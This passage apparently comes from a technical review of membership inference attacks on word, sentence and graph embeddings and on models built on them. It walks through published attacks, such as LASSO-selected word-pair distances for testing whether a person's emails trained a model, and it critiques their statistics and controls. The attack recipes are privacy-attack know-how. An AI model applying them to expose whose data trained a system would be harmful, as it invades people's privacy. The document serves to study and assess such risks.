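For single sentence pairs, the advantage stayed below 0.1 for both encoders at every level of word frequency, and the learned similarity improved it only slightly. The attack on whole books did better, reaching an advantage of 0.3 with the learned similarity for books with sentences whose words are rare on average.

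In their introduction, Song and Raghunathan report a 30% improvement over random guessing for both word and sentence embeddings. For sentence embeddings, this figure comes from testing whole books in the most exposed frequency range with the learned similarity, so it does not mean that an attacker can recognise a single sentence or pair equally well.

The weak result for pairs is plausible because the two kinds of model store what they learn differently. A rare word has its own row in the embedding table, and only a few windows update that row. A rare sentence can leave a trace only in shared weights, which 40 million other sentences also adjusted.

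### How far averaging can help

Suppose member pairs score an eighth of a standard deviation higher than non-member pairs on average, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The best threshold then gives an advantage of 0.05. Averaging the scores of 100 independent pairs keeps the gap the same but divides the standard deviation by 10, the square root of 100. The gap is then 1.25 standard deviations, and the advantage rises to 0.47.

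Pairs from one book are not independent. For one thing, neighbouring pairs share a sentence. This costs the attacker little: even if neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the mean only about doubles, and twice as many pairs make up for it. The bigger problem is what all the pairs in a book have in common, such as its author, genre and share of dialogue. If any two pairs from the same book have correlation ρ, and a single score has variance σ², the variance of the mean is

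σ² · [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

This never falls below ρσ², however long the book is. Even a correlation of 0.03 removes most of the benefit:

| Pairs averaged | Advantage if pairs are independent | Advantage if ρ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

*Invented example with the same gap between members and non-members throughout.*

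Forty million sentences from about 7,000 books is roughly 5,700 sentences per book. If Song and Raghunathan averaged over whole books, the attack would have been nearly perfect with independent pairs, so an advantage of 0.3 would suggest that the pairs are strongly dependent. But they do not state how many sentences they took from each book, and about 40 independent pairs would also give an advantage of 0.3 in this example.

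The average gap shrinks if the model trained on only part of a text. If one pair in ten was in the training data, the gap is a tenth as large, and the attacker needs a hundred times as many independent pairs to compensate. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), a paper on tests for leaked benchmark questions, notes that when scores are pooled, an auditor cannot determine from a valid p-value what fraction of leaked items the test could have detected.

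### Style and genre

Sentence embeddings carry a lot of information about style. In a separate experiment, Song and Raghunathan trained a classifier on 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author to identify who wrote other sentences. It did best with dual-encoder embeddings. Song and Raghunathan suggest this is because an author's sentences tend to occur next to each other in the training data, so training moves their embeddings closer together.

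The same effect should raise the membership score of any book with a uniform style, whether or not the encoder trained on it. If the books in the training half were chosen at random, this only adds noise. If the halves differ in genre, the attack can succeed by recognising the genre. Song and Raghunathan do not explain how they chose the halves.

The learned similarity has another problem, which a random split would not solve. If the labelled pairs come from the same books as the test pairs, W can learn the styles and character names of the member books. An attacker with such pairs already knows whether those books were in the training data, because the labels reveal it. A clean test would fit W on some books and apply it only to others. Song and Raghunathan do not say whether they did this, so the 0.3 result is less reliable than the weaker result for the plain dot product.

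*Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP* (Gomez, 2026) shows that such differences can be misleading. CLIP models place images and their captions in one embedding space. Earlier tests took members from one collection of captioned images and non-members from others. Gomez trained a simple classifier on the words of the captions, without querying CLIP, and it separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.98. When members and non-members came from the same source, its AUC was 0.50. Running such a classifier on the two halves of BookCorpus would show whether their vocabulary alone reveals membership.

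### Tests on later encoders

There is little evidence on current text encoders, and the best-controlled test of the similarity attack, by Gomez, used images and captions. Gomez set aside non-members from the same pool as the training data, then trained three CLIP models from scratch with 32 passes each. The attack compares an image's embedding with its caption's. Its AUC was 0.94 for the model trained on 4 million pairs, 0.63 for 40 million and 0.51 for 400 million. On the 400-million-pair model, it identified 1.07% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, about the same as guessing.

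Gomez also derives a bound on the average gap between members and non-members, proportional to T/N for T passes over N pairs. The proof sketch is not convincing. Gomez bounds how far one example moves the model's weights, then treats that as a bound on how far all of training moves them. The sketch also assumes that training doesn't change the similarity of unseen pairs, although a useful encoder has to raise it. The measurements are better evidence, since the observed gap fell almost exactly in proportion to 1/N.

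If the same pattern holds for text, it would help explain Song and Raghunathan's weak result for sentence pairs. Their encoders made only one or five passes over tens of millions of sentences. Under the normal-curve assumption, Gomez's AUC at 40 million pairs corresponds to an advantage of about 0.18, and cutting 32 passes to five would reduce it to about 0.03. This is only a rough check because the models differ so much.

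An attacker with access to the weights can do slightly better. Gomez combined the loss on a pair with the size of its gradient, which indicates how much further training on the pair would change the embeddings. On the largest model, this attack reached an AUC of 0.53 and found 1.75% of members at a false positive rate of 1%.

*Inside the Black Box* (Xin, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher figures for BERT and three similar text encoders, which learn mainly by predicting missing words rather than by comparing pairs. The attacker sees only the output of a classifier or question-answering system built on the encoder, and trains a small network on the outputs for 30,000 known training passages and a set of non-members. For BERT, precision was about 0.77 to 0.87, depending on the task.

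The members came from Wikipedia and BookCorpus and the non-members from other data sets, including film reviews, so the attack could have worked by detecting the source. Xin and colleagues tried two controls for this. With non-members from a collection of story-like web text, accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.92 across tasks. With GPT-3.5 paraphrases of the training passages, BERT's accuracy fell to between 0.56 and 0.61 on three classification tasks but was still 0.83 on the other two.

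Neither control is conclusive. A paraphrase keeps the meaning but has a machine's style, and in the examples Xin and colleagues print, many of the originals lack capitals and punctuation while the paraphrases have both. Text from the same source that the encoder's developers held out of training would be a better control, but such text is hard to find for public encoders.

Pu and Takhirov (2024), in *Embedding Attacks Project*, found much less leakage. They trained attack networks on the internal embeddings of text classifiers, apparently drawing members and non-members from the same data set. The attacks reached an AUC of 0.61 against a BERT model trained on film reviews and 0.53 against a small Transformer trained on news. Because the classifiers were trained with labels, these results are only indirect evidence about general-purpose encoders.

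For retrieval, *Beyond Raw Context Transfer* (2026) includes a small test of a projector, a trained component that turns documents into vectors that organisations can exchange instead of the text. The attacker tries to reconstruct each document from its vector and takes a close reconstruction as a sign of membership. With 500 training documents and 500 held-out ones from a question-answering data set, the AUC was 0.567 after the first stage of training and 0.573 after the second. Chance variation at this sample size is about 0.02, so the leak is probably real, but the difference between the stages is within that range. The second stage substantially reduced how much text the attacker could reconstruct, but it did not measurably reduce the membership leak.

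As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a membership test of a commercial embedding service. An outsider rarely knows which texts such a model trained on, and texts written after its release differ from older ones in ways other than membership. Published attacks on these services have other aims. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, reconstructed short texts from their vectors. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions exactly, ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces. This is a serious risk for anyone who stores such vectors, whether or not OpenAI trained on the instructions. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, identified which encoder a search system uses from the documents it returns.

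### Membership in a retrieval database

Several recent attacks test whether a document is in the database of a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system. These systems use an encoder to find relevant documents and pass them to a language model, which writes the answer. *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (2024) distinguishes membership in the database from membership in the training data of the encoder or the language model, and tests only the first. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (2026) tests for membership among the stored examples that a question-answering system uses.

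The database is easier to attack than the training data. *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) explains that attacks on the training data of large language models succeed less often because there is so much of it, whereas a RAG system passes a few retrieved documents directly to the model. A successful attack on the database is therefore not evidence that the encoder memorized its training data. The owner of a database can delete a document, but removing what an encoder learned from that document requires retraining the encoder.

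## Testing a person's emails by distances between word pairs

An attacker who wants to know whether a model was trained on a mailbox does not need to recognise any particular one of its thousands of windows, so Mahloujifar and colleagues test whole collections of emails. In their version of the coin game, a challenger trains an embedding on the data of n users. The coin determines whether the last user's data set is the target's emails or a fresh set from the same population, so the number of users is the same either way. The attacker has the target's emails, can look up the vector of any word, and guesses how the coin landed. Repeating the game with one person's emails measures that person's exposure, whereas the usual definition gives an average over everyone.

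The attacker needs the emails themselves, so the attack is better suited to a person who wants to find out whether a company trained on her own correspondence than to a stranger. Mahloujifar and colleagues have in mind someone testing her own emails.

### Finding the telling pairs

A few hundred shadow embeddings, some trained with the person's emails and some without, are far too few to train a classifier that compares all their vectors. With 10,000 words and 80 dimensions per word, each embedding contains 800,000 numbers.

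The coordinates are also arbitrary, because rotating both of skip-gram's tables leaves its training objective unchanged. Suppose one training run puts "Maria" at (1, 0) and "insulin" at (0, 1), and another produces the same arrangement after a quarter turn, with "Maria" at (0, 1) and "insulin" at (−1, 0). The two embeddings are equally good, but "Maria" now has the old coordinates of "insulin". The distance between the two words is √2 in both. Shifting every vector by the same amount would also preserve this distance, but a shift generally changes the training objective, so rotation is the bigger problem in practice.

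Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore use distances, and only those between adjacent words in the target's emails, which training on the emails should affect most. A text with 2,000 different words has almost two million possible pairs, but at most 1,999 adjacent ones if each word occurs once. The attack has five steps:

1. Draw many training sets from text that resembles the target model's training data, and include the emails in half of them.
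2. Train a Word2Vec embedding on each set.
3. In every embedding, measure the distance between each pair of adjacent words from the emails.
4. Fit a linear rule that gives about +1 for embeddings trained with the emails and −1 for the others.
5. Look up the words that the rule uses in the target embedding, and answer "member" if the result is positive.

With d₁ to dₛ for the distances, the rule is l = β + α₁d₁ + … + αₛdₛ. The attacker chooses the weights by LASSO, a form of regression that minimises

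Σ (1 − l)² over embeddings with the emails + Σ (1 + l)² over embeddings without them + λ · Σ |αⱼ|

The last term penalises every weight and sets most of them to exactly zero. With k shadow models, Mahloujifar and colleagues set λ to 1/√k so that the rule keeps at most 50 pairs. Without a penalty, a rule that uses more pairs than there are shadow embeddings could separate those embeddings perfectly by chance and fail on the target.

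An invented example of the rule is l = 1.9 − 0.8 · d("Maria", "insulin") − 0.6 · d("kayak", "invoice"). If the two distances in the target embedding are 1.0 and 1.2, l is 0.38 and the attacker answers "member". If they are 1.6 and 1.7, l is −0.40 and the attacker answers "non-member".

This design avoids two weaknesses of the window test. The shadow embeddings without the emails show how close two words are anyway, so a pair such as "doctors" and "patients" does not count as evidence of membership just because it is close in every embedding. The weights can also be positive or negative, which is useful because closeness is not always the right signal, as Abdalla and colleagues found with names and diagnoses.

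Mahloujifar and colleagues give "remote" and "work" as an example of an informative pair, because the words appear together much more in emails from late 2020 than in earlier ones. But anyone's emails from late 2020 would bring these words together. If the shadow data come from the same months, the pair doesn't help distinguish one person's emails from another's, and LASSO should drop it. If the shadow data come from 2015, the pair looks like excellent evidence, and the attacker will wrongly conclude that a model trained on other people's 2020 emails was trained on the target's.

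### Results on the Enron emails

Mahloujifar and colleagues trained Word2Vec on 10,000 emails from Enron, an energy company whose correspondence became public during a federal investigation. They used 80 dimensions, a window size of 5 and 20 passes over the text. The target collections ranged from 1 to 100 emails. For each setting, they drew ten collections and played the game five times with each, for a total of 50 trials.

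The attack reached about 90% accuracy, an advantage of about 0.8. It did better with larger collections and with more shadow models, up to about 200. It had some success even with a single email.

These figures are far above the advantage of roughly 0.3 for windows, but the tasks differ too much to compare them directly. A collection of 100 emails is 1% of this training set, while a window is a tiny fraction of 75,000 Wikipedia articles. In a corpus of ten million emails, most word pairs that are unique among 10,000 emails would also occur elsewhere, and one more occurrence would move their vectors much less. The attacker also has to train new shadow embeddings for every target collection, which is practical for 10,000 emails but not for a corpus of 220 billion tokens.

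The word pairs that reveal membership consist of fairly ordinary words that are unusual only together, because the training setup excludes very rare words. Before training, Mahloujifar and colleagues replaced every word missing from a public dictionary with a dummy word, and they set Word2Vec to ignore words that occur fewer than 20 times in the training data. This makes the result more relevant to everyday writing than a test that needs a rare surname.

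The cut-off of 20 occurrences might leak membership. A word with 19 occurrences elsewhere and one in the target's emails reaches the cut-off only if those emails are in the training set. Its vector is then trained instead of left untrained, which could change it much more than the pull between neighbouring words would. Mahloujifar and colleagues fixed the vocabulary in advance to rule out trivial attacks, but do not report how many of the chosen pairs contain a word near the cut-off.

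The accuracy in each setting also comes from only fifty trials, so at 90% its standard error is about four percentage points, and more if some of the ten collections are easier than others. Only about 25 of those trials have a non-member as the target, which is too few to measure a false positive rate of 1%. If one candidate in a hundred were a member, and the test misclassified 10% of members and 10% of non-members, only about 8% of the candidates it labelled as members would be members.

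### Random emails, other companies and partial use

Mahloujifar and colleagues write that the Enron data do not define users, so their test imitates users by grouping random emails instead of using real mailboxes. But the catalogue entry for the Library of Congress' *Enron email dataset* (2015) describes data from about 150 users, organised into folders. Real mailboxes could be easier to detect, because a person repeats the same signature, project names and phrases, which strengthens the trace of those word pairs. They could also be harder to detect, because colleagues receive and quote each other's messages, so much of one person's text may be in the training data even when that person's mailbox is not.

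An attacker may not have other emails from the same company, so Mahloujifar and colleagues also trained shadow embeddings on emails from "Avocado", the pseudonym of a defunct information technology company, and attacked embeddings trained on Enron emails. The attack still succeeded, provided the attacker trained enough shadow models. But a pair such as "gas" and "pipeline" would be unusual at a software company and routine at Enron, so an attacker using a rule fitted on Avocado could mistake Enron's ordinary vocabulary for evidence that a person's emails were in the training data. Both collections are business correspondence, so shadow data from a different kind of writing would be a harder test.

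In another variant, the model's owner trains on only a random part of each user's emails, and the attacker does not know which part. The attacker can adapt by training the shadow embeddings on similar random parts. LASSO then gives weight to more pairs, because any single pair may be missing from the target's training data. If the owner uses half the emails, a rule based on one pair from one email loses its evidence half the time. With ten pairs from ten different emails, the chance that all of them are missing is about one in a thousand. Mahloujifar and colleagues report that the adapted attack still works, although each missing pair weakens the combined evidence.

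### A spam filter that returns only labels

Most users never see the embedding inside a product. Mahloujifar and colleagues tested whether membership still leaks through a spam classifier that outputs only "spam" or "not spam". They trained an embedding on the emails of 30 random Avocado users, used it to convert Enron emails into vectors, and trained a linear classifier on those vectors. The classifier was about 93% accurate. The attacker tries to determine whether a particular Avocado user's text was in the embedding's training data, but sees only the output of the classifier, which was trained on Enron emails.

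The attacker selects telling words as before, then appends each one up to five times to each of 100 random emails. The classifier's labels for all these versions form a pattern. The attacker collects the same kind of pattern from 500 shadow classifiers, each built on its own shadow embedding, and trains a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) to recognise classifiers whose embedding was trained on the target's text.

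An attacker can use a classifier's labels to detect a small movement of a word's vector by counting how many times the word must be added to an email to change its label. Suppose the classifier averages the scores of an email's words and labels the email "not spam" if the average is positive. An email of ten words with an average of 0.2 has a total of 2.0. Appending a word with a score of −0.5 changes the label at the fourth repetition, when the total reaches zero. If training on the target's emails has moved that word's vector and changed its score to −0.7, the label changes at the third repetition. Mahloujifar and colleagues reason similarly that two words close together in the embedding should change the label after similar numbers of repetitions.

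| Sentences in the target's data | Accuracy, separate data | Accuracy, shared data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

*Accuracy of the attack on the spam classifier when different emails, or the same ones, trained the embedding and the classifier.*

The figures for separate data are better evidence that a model built on an embedding can leak membership in the embedding's training data, because the target's text could affect the model's answers only through the embedding. With shared data, the same text also trained the classifier, which may have leaked membership on its own. Mahloujifar and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy with shared data to less randomness, which is compatible with a leak from either the embedding or the classifier. The lowest figure, 0.65, has a reported spread of about eight percentage points, so it is less than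 two spreads above guessing.

The attack needs many queries. If the rule keeps 50 pairs made up of 100 different words, the attacker has to submit 100 × 100 × 5 = 50,000 altered emails. A spam filter's operator could notice tens of thousands of emails that each end in a word repeated several times.

### A language model's next word

For text generation, Mahloujifar and colleagues attacked a two-layer LSTM that predicts the next word, as a phone keyboard does. They used 100 Avocado users for the attacker's preparation and another 100 for the test, and trained the model on 50 of the test users. They did this five times with different random splits of the test users.

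The attacker again selects telling word pairs for each user. For every sentence in the user's emails that contains such a pair, the attacker feeds the model the text up to and including the pair's first word. If the model's top prediction is the pair's second word for at least one sentence, the attacker declares the user a member. For example, given the sentence "doctors gave Maria insulin yesterday" and the pair "Maria insulin", the attacker would enter "doctors gave Maria" and check whether the model's top prediction is "insulin".

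| Pairs used | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected with shadow embeddings | 0.708 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| All of the user's pairs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| All except those in a public dictionary | 0.637 | 0.69 | 0.478 |

*Results against the language model. Recall is the share of members found.*

The baseline of 0.5 is weak. Its rule needs only one correct prediction, and everyone writes phrases like "thank you", so it flags every user. The attack's margin over the dictionary baseline is more informative. That margin comes entirely from finding more members, since the attack's precision is slightly lower.

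A precision of 0.67 with a recall of 0.82 means that the attack flags about 41 of 50 members and 20 of 50 non-members. If only one in a hundred candidates were a member, about 2% of the people it flags would be members. The rule also has no threshold to tighten, and it treats users unequally because someone who wrote many sentences has more chances of producing a correct prediction. Requiring several correct predictions, or a minimum share of correct predictions, would be an easy improvement.

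Some of the false accusations could occur because a message between two employees may be in both mailboxes, so the model may have trained on text from users whom the test counts as non-members. According to *Avocado Research Email Collection* (Oard, 2015), most of the 279 accounts belonged to individual employees, but others were shared accounts such as "Leads".

This attack needs shadow word embeddings but no shadow language models, although Mahloujifar and colleagues describe it as needing no shadow models at all. To choose the pairs, the attacker still goes through the full preparation, which includes training shadow Word2Vec embeddings with and without each user's emails. The attack does save work, because these embeddings take much less compute to train than language models.

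They also say that the embedding attack "transfers" to the language model, but the LSTM never used the attacked Word2Vec vectors. It learned its own embeddings from random starting values, and its prediction depends on the whole network. The experiment shows that word pairs that reveal membership in one kind of model also reveal it in another, but it isn't evidence that the embedding layer is the source of the leak.

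Thomas, Adelani and colleagues, in *Investigating the Impact of Pre-trained Word Embeddings on Memorization in Neural Networks*, examined the reverse case, where the secret is in the language model's training data and the embedding comes from elsewhere. They planted the sentence "john is suffering from alzheimers" among 2,000 training sentences and ranked every possible ending by the probability the model gave it. The model memorised the secret in fewer passes with GloVe vectors as input than with random vectors, and larger embeddings generally leaked at least as much as smaller ones of the same type. The results are not fully consistent, since in one experiment memorisation with GloVe reached its maximum after 12 passes, but a table for 40 passes reports less than half that maximum. If the main finding holds, a public embedding that contains no secret can still speed up the memorisation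 of private text.

Anyone who has a large language model's weights can also inspect its embedding table. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* reports that about 936 tokens have unusually short vectors in GPT-oss, a family of models whose weights OpenAI has published. The suggested reason is that these tokens never occurred in training, so only weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at each step, changed their vectors. Vector length may therefore reveal whether a token was in the training data, but not which document contained it.

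### Later tests of people and collections

Mahloujifar and colleagues expected their attack to work on larger language models but left testing this to future work. Later studies still test for a person or a collection, but they mostly use the likelihood that a language model assigns to text instead of word distances.

Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, removed the requirement that the attacker hold the training emails. Their attacker has other texts x₁ to xₘ by the same person and computes

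score = (1/m) · Σ log [ p(xᵢ) / p_ref(xᵢ) ]

where p is the probability under the fine-tuned model and p_ref the probability under a reference model, such as the same model before fine-tuning. One reference model replaces the shadow models, which would be infeasible to train at this scale. Kandpal and colleagues split the Enron emails by sender into 136 real users, and set aside a tenth of each user's emails for the attacker. Across their data sets, the attack was at times nearly perfect. It worked best on people who supplied much of the training data or wrote unlike everyone else. Adding a shared feature, such as a signature, to a user's texts made that user easier to detect, so the repetition missing from random groups of Enron emails does matter.

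*Membership Inference Attacks Against NLP Classification Models* extends user-level tests to text classifiers. For language models that return only text, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes an attack close to the next-word test. The attacker gives the model the beginning of a document several times and measures how much its continuations overlap with the real one. This gives a graded score instead of a result that depends on a single word. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) uses embeddings to count generated words that are close in meaning to the real one. The average AUC was about 0.85 to 0.87 with modern encoders, and Word2Vec did substantially worse.

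Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) provide the best-controlled evidence on collections in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pre-training for OLMo 2 1B, an open language model. They inserted one randomly chosen document from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents into the training data and held out the other. An official run with otherwise identical data but no insertions served as the control.

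Even with that ideal reference, testing previously unseen documents one at a time gave an AUC of 0.767 and found only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. With 13 matched pairs, however, the test had an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was used for training, at the 5% significance level. An outsider who had only the published model from before this stage would need 87 pairs. These results support testing collections, but the owner of a mailbox rarely has a matching set of emails known to have stayed out of training.

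Banaei and colleagues also measured a problem very similar to the one with "remote" and "work". Under the altered model, the log-likelihood of scientific papers they never inserted rose by 0.042 per token. Inserting a paper added only another 0.023. Without similar non-members for comparison, an effect of the subject would therefore have looked like an effect of membership.

### Reading the private text from changed vectors

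The attacks so far start with a text and test whether the model trained on it. Invernet, a method by Hayet and colleagues, instead uses the change between public and fine-tuned vectors to predict which words occurred together in a private text. It worked best when the attacker simulated the private training on 30 samples of 25 articles each. Samples of 50 articles did slightly worse, perhaps because they overlap more, so the attacker's network learns less from them.

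Hayet and colleagues also assembled sentence fragments from the predicted neighbours of a word. Human judges rated about 25% of them as similar to a real sentence in the private text, 55% as fairly similar and 20% as dissimilar. These ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the private articles came from a news section that the attacker's own data also covered. An attacker could therefore guess many plausible neighbours of "economy" without seeing the changed vectors, and none of the baselines tests such guesses. The method also cannot recover words absent from the public vocabulary, which would exclude many private names.

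*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to whole language models. The attacker has a large pool of public text and the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. For each text in the pool, the attacker computes the gradient, the direction in which training on that text would push the weights. A greedy search then selects texts whose gradients add up to the observed change in the weights.

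A new news classifier trained on 1,000 selected texts reached 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for random texts and 88% for the real training data. The selected texts were hardly closer in content to the real data than random texts were, with a vocabulary overlap of 85% against 82%. Morris and colleagues thus recovered data that can train a model for the same task, which is useful for copying a model but does not establish that any particular document was in the training set.

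Two methods recover broader facts about fine-tuning data. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning, and ranks the tokens whose scores rose most. *WARP* (2026) uses a model's weights to estimate the proportions of different kinds of data in its training mix. Either could reveal that a company fine-tuned a model on medical correspondence, but identifying whose correspondence it was would still require a membership test.

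## Testing a graph node by prediction confidence or by its vector

A word embedding gives an attacker only vectors, but a graph neural network that classifies nodes also returns a prediction vector. The largest entry in the prediction vector is the model's confidence, which is a convenient membership signal. In 2020, Duddu and colleagues used this confidence to test whether a node was in the training graph. They compared this test with a shadow-model attack, and in a third attack they tried to identify members from the node embeddings alone.

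### A threshold on the largest probability

The confidence attack has three steps:

1. Query the target model about the node.
2. Take the largest probability in the prediction vector, which is the confidence score.
3. Answer "member" if the score is above a threshold, and "non-member" otherwise.

The attack exploits overfitting. Training keeps raising the probability of a labelled node's correct class long after the model has started to classify the node correctly, because doing so still lowers the loss, from 0.51 at a probability of 0.6 to 0.03 at 0.97. Training does this directly only for the labelled training nodes, so a new node gets a high probability only if it is similar enough to them.

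In an invented example, a model classifies papers in a citation network into three topics. It trained on the first paper and returns (0.96, 0.03, 0.01) for it. The second paper is on the same topic but was not in the training graph, and the model returns (0.64, 0.27, 0.09). Both predictions are correct, but an attacker who labels a paper a member when its top score exceeds 0.85 would tell the two apart. A third paper, also new, might use the topic's most typical vocabulary and score 0.93, and the attacker would wrongly call it a member. A single threshold doesn't account for nodes that are easy to classify even when the model has not trained on them, so later attacks calibrate the test to each node.

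The confidence attack does not require the node's true class, which makes it easier to carry out but discards information. If a node is a paper and the model gives it a probability of 0.90 for the wrong topic, the attack flags it as a member. An attacker who knew the right topic would see a high loss and conclude that the paper was not a member.

Lassila and colleagues describe the earlier attacks on node membership as exclusively classifier-based, but the confidence attack trains no attack model.

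### Results on three citation networks

Duddu and colleagues used Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, three standard data sets in which the nodes are scientific papers and the edges are citations. The features record which words a paper uses, and the classes are topics. Cora has 2,708 papers in seven classes, Citeseer has 3,312 in six, and Pubmed has 19,717 papers about diabetes in three. Training was inductive, with 1,000 test nodes for each data set. Both attacks on predictions targeted GraphSAGE, a model designed for inductive training.

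The rival attack follows the shadow-model method of *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). The attacker knows the target's architecture and has a graph from the same source as the target's training graph, but with no nodes in common. The attacker uses that graph to train a single shadow model and then the attack classifier.

| Data set | Training nodes | Confidence attack: accuracy | Advantage | Shadow attack: accuracy | Advantage |
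|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 140 | 78.28% | 0.57 | 62.06% | 0.24 |
| Citeseer | 120 | 63.75% | 0.28 | 60.87% | 0.22 |
| Pubmed | 60 | 60.89% | 0.22 | 55.51% | 0.11 |

*Accuracies from Duddu and colleagues. The advantages follow from their formula, 2 × (accuracy − 0.5).*

The advantages in the table for Cora and Citeseer differ from those Duddu and colleagues print. For the confidence attack, they print 27.48% for Cora and 56.56% for Citeseer, but their formula gives 56.56% for Cora and 27.50% for Citeseer. They make the same error for the shadow attack, printing 21.74% for Cora and 24.12% for Citeseer when the formula gives the reverse. The Pubmed values are correct. Their chart shows Citeseer first and their text lists Cora first, so they probably copied the advantages in the chart's order. The accuracies are more trustworthy because the introduction lists them in the same order.

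Surprisingly, the attacker with less knowledge did better on all three data sets. Duddu and colleagues explain that the confidence score comes directly from the target, whereas the shadow attack learns from a substitute. This cannot fully explain the result, because the shadow attack also receives the target's prediction vector, which contains the confidence score, so a well-trained attack classifier could have learned the threshold rule. If the shadow training set was as small as the target's, the classifier had at most 140 examples of members to learn from. The confidence attack may also have benefited from a threshold chosen in hindsight.

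A useful and even simpler baseline would have been to call a node a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. If a model correctly classifies every training node and 80% of new nodes, this rule has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0.8, for an advantage of 0.20. It would match the confidence attack at a test accuracy of about 73% on Citeseer and 78% on Pubmed, which are ordinary values for these data sets. On Cora, the test accuracy would have to be as low as 43%, so the confidence score probably adds something there. Unlike the confidence attack, the baseline requires the node's true class.

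### Choosing a threshold without known members

Duddu and colleagues say the confidence attack needs no auxiliary knowledge, meaning that the attacker has neither similar data nor the target's architecture. But the attacker still needs a threshold. Duddu and colleagues write that the attacker tries different values and selects the one that best suits the application. By trying values, the attacker can learn how many nodes each threshold flags, but not how many of those nodes are members. Learning that requires some nodes of known membership or a shadow model, so the attack then needs auxiliary knowledge.

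In their survey, Zhang and colleagues say only that the attack's threshold "can be set or learned". A fixed threshold would not transfer well between models, because the largest of seven probabilities can be as low as 0.14, while the largest of three is at least 0.33. Models also differ in how close to 1 their training pushes the probabilities.

An attacker could limit false accusations using only known non-members. They could query the model about papers published after its release and set the threshold so that only 1% of those papers exceed it. This works if the newer papers score like older non-members, which is doubtful in a field whose vocabulary changes quickly. The attacker still could not estimate how many members the threshold finds. Duddu and colleagues report only accuracy for their membership attacks, so their results do not provide that estimate either.

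If the threshold was chosen to maximize accuracy on the test nodes, the reported accuracies are somewhat too high. With 60 members and 1,000 non-members, the best threshold for a score unrelated to membership would still reach a balanced accuracy of about 54% on average by fitting noise. The 60.89% on Pubmed is well above that, but the possible bias is a reason to treat it as an upper estimate.

### Very small training sets

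There are far more non-members than members. Cora has 140 members and 1,000 test nodes, so an attacker who always answers "non-member" is right about 88% of the time if every node counts equally. On Pubmed, the same attacker is right about 94% of the time. Both figures are higher than any accuracy in the table. Duddu and colleagues treat 50% as random guessing, so they presumably either tested equal numbers of members and non-members or gave the two groups equal weight, but they do not say which.

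The Pubmed results are also imprecise because there are so few members. A true positive rate measured on 60 nodes has a standard error of about six percentage points, so balanced accuracy has a standard error of at least three points. The shadow attack's 55.51% is therefore less than two standard errors above guessing, while the confidence attack's 60.89% is more clearly above it.

Even at the proportions of members and non-members in these data sets, most nodes the confidence attack flags as members would be non-members. If its error rate is the same for both groups, it would flag about 110 members and 217 non-members on Cora, so about a third of the flagged nodes would be members. On Pubmed it would flag about 37 members and 391 non-members, so fewer than one in ten flagged nodes would be members.

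In the conference version of their paper, Duddu and colleagues stress that they used standard architectures and training settings and did not overfit any model on purpose. Deliberate overfitting therefore did not exaggerate the leak. But the training sets contain only 20 papers per class, and each Cora paper has 1,433 word features, so a network can fit the training papers almost perfectly without learning much about the topics. A hospital that trains on thousands of labelled patients should expect less overfitting, though these experiments do not measure how much less.

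The small sample may also have left little graph to train on. If the 140 Cora papers were a random sample and made up the whole training graph, only about 15 of the 5,429 citations would connect two of them on average. The number would be about six for Citeseer and less than one for Pubmed. The target models would then have learned almost entirely from isolated nodes, and the results would be weak evidence about neighbour aggregation. If the training graph also contained unlabelled papers, there would be more edges, but those papers would have influenced training without counting as members. Duddu and colleagues do not make clear which they did. They also do not specify whether the attacker submits a node alone or with its neighbours, a choice that later attacks exploit and that can change the result considerably.

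### Clustering the node vectors

In the third attack, the attacker receives the embeddings that the network computes while making its predictions. Duddu and colleagues consider this realistic for federated learning, where several parties train a model together and can observe intermediate results. They also consider the case of published embeddings. The attack is relevant to a published table only if the table includes nodes from outside the training graph, because otherwise a node's presence in the table already reveals its membership.

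The attack uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress data and then restore it. The encoder reduces a node's embedding Ψ(v) to a single number, and the decoder tries to recover the embedding from that number. Training minimises

‖Ψ(v) − decoder(encoder(Ψ(v)))‖²

The attacker then uses K-means, a standard clustering method, to divide the numbers into two groups, and labels one group as members. For single numbers, this is the same as setting a threshold halfway between the two groups' averages.

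No step in this procedure uses membership information. The autoencoder keeps the single number that best restores the vector, and in a network trained to separate topics, that number may well reflect the topic. Suppose training pushes members in one class to about +3 and members in another to about −3, while non-members end up near +1 and −1. Members are then easy to recognise by their distance from zero, but K-means places its boundary at zero and separates the two classes, with members and non-members on both sides.

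Duddu and colleagues attribute the attack's success to training, which adjusts the weights to make classes easier to tell apart in the training data. This explains why members of different classes move away from each other, but not why members as a group should move away from non-members.

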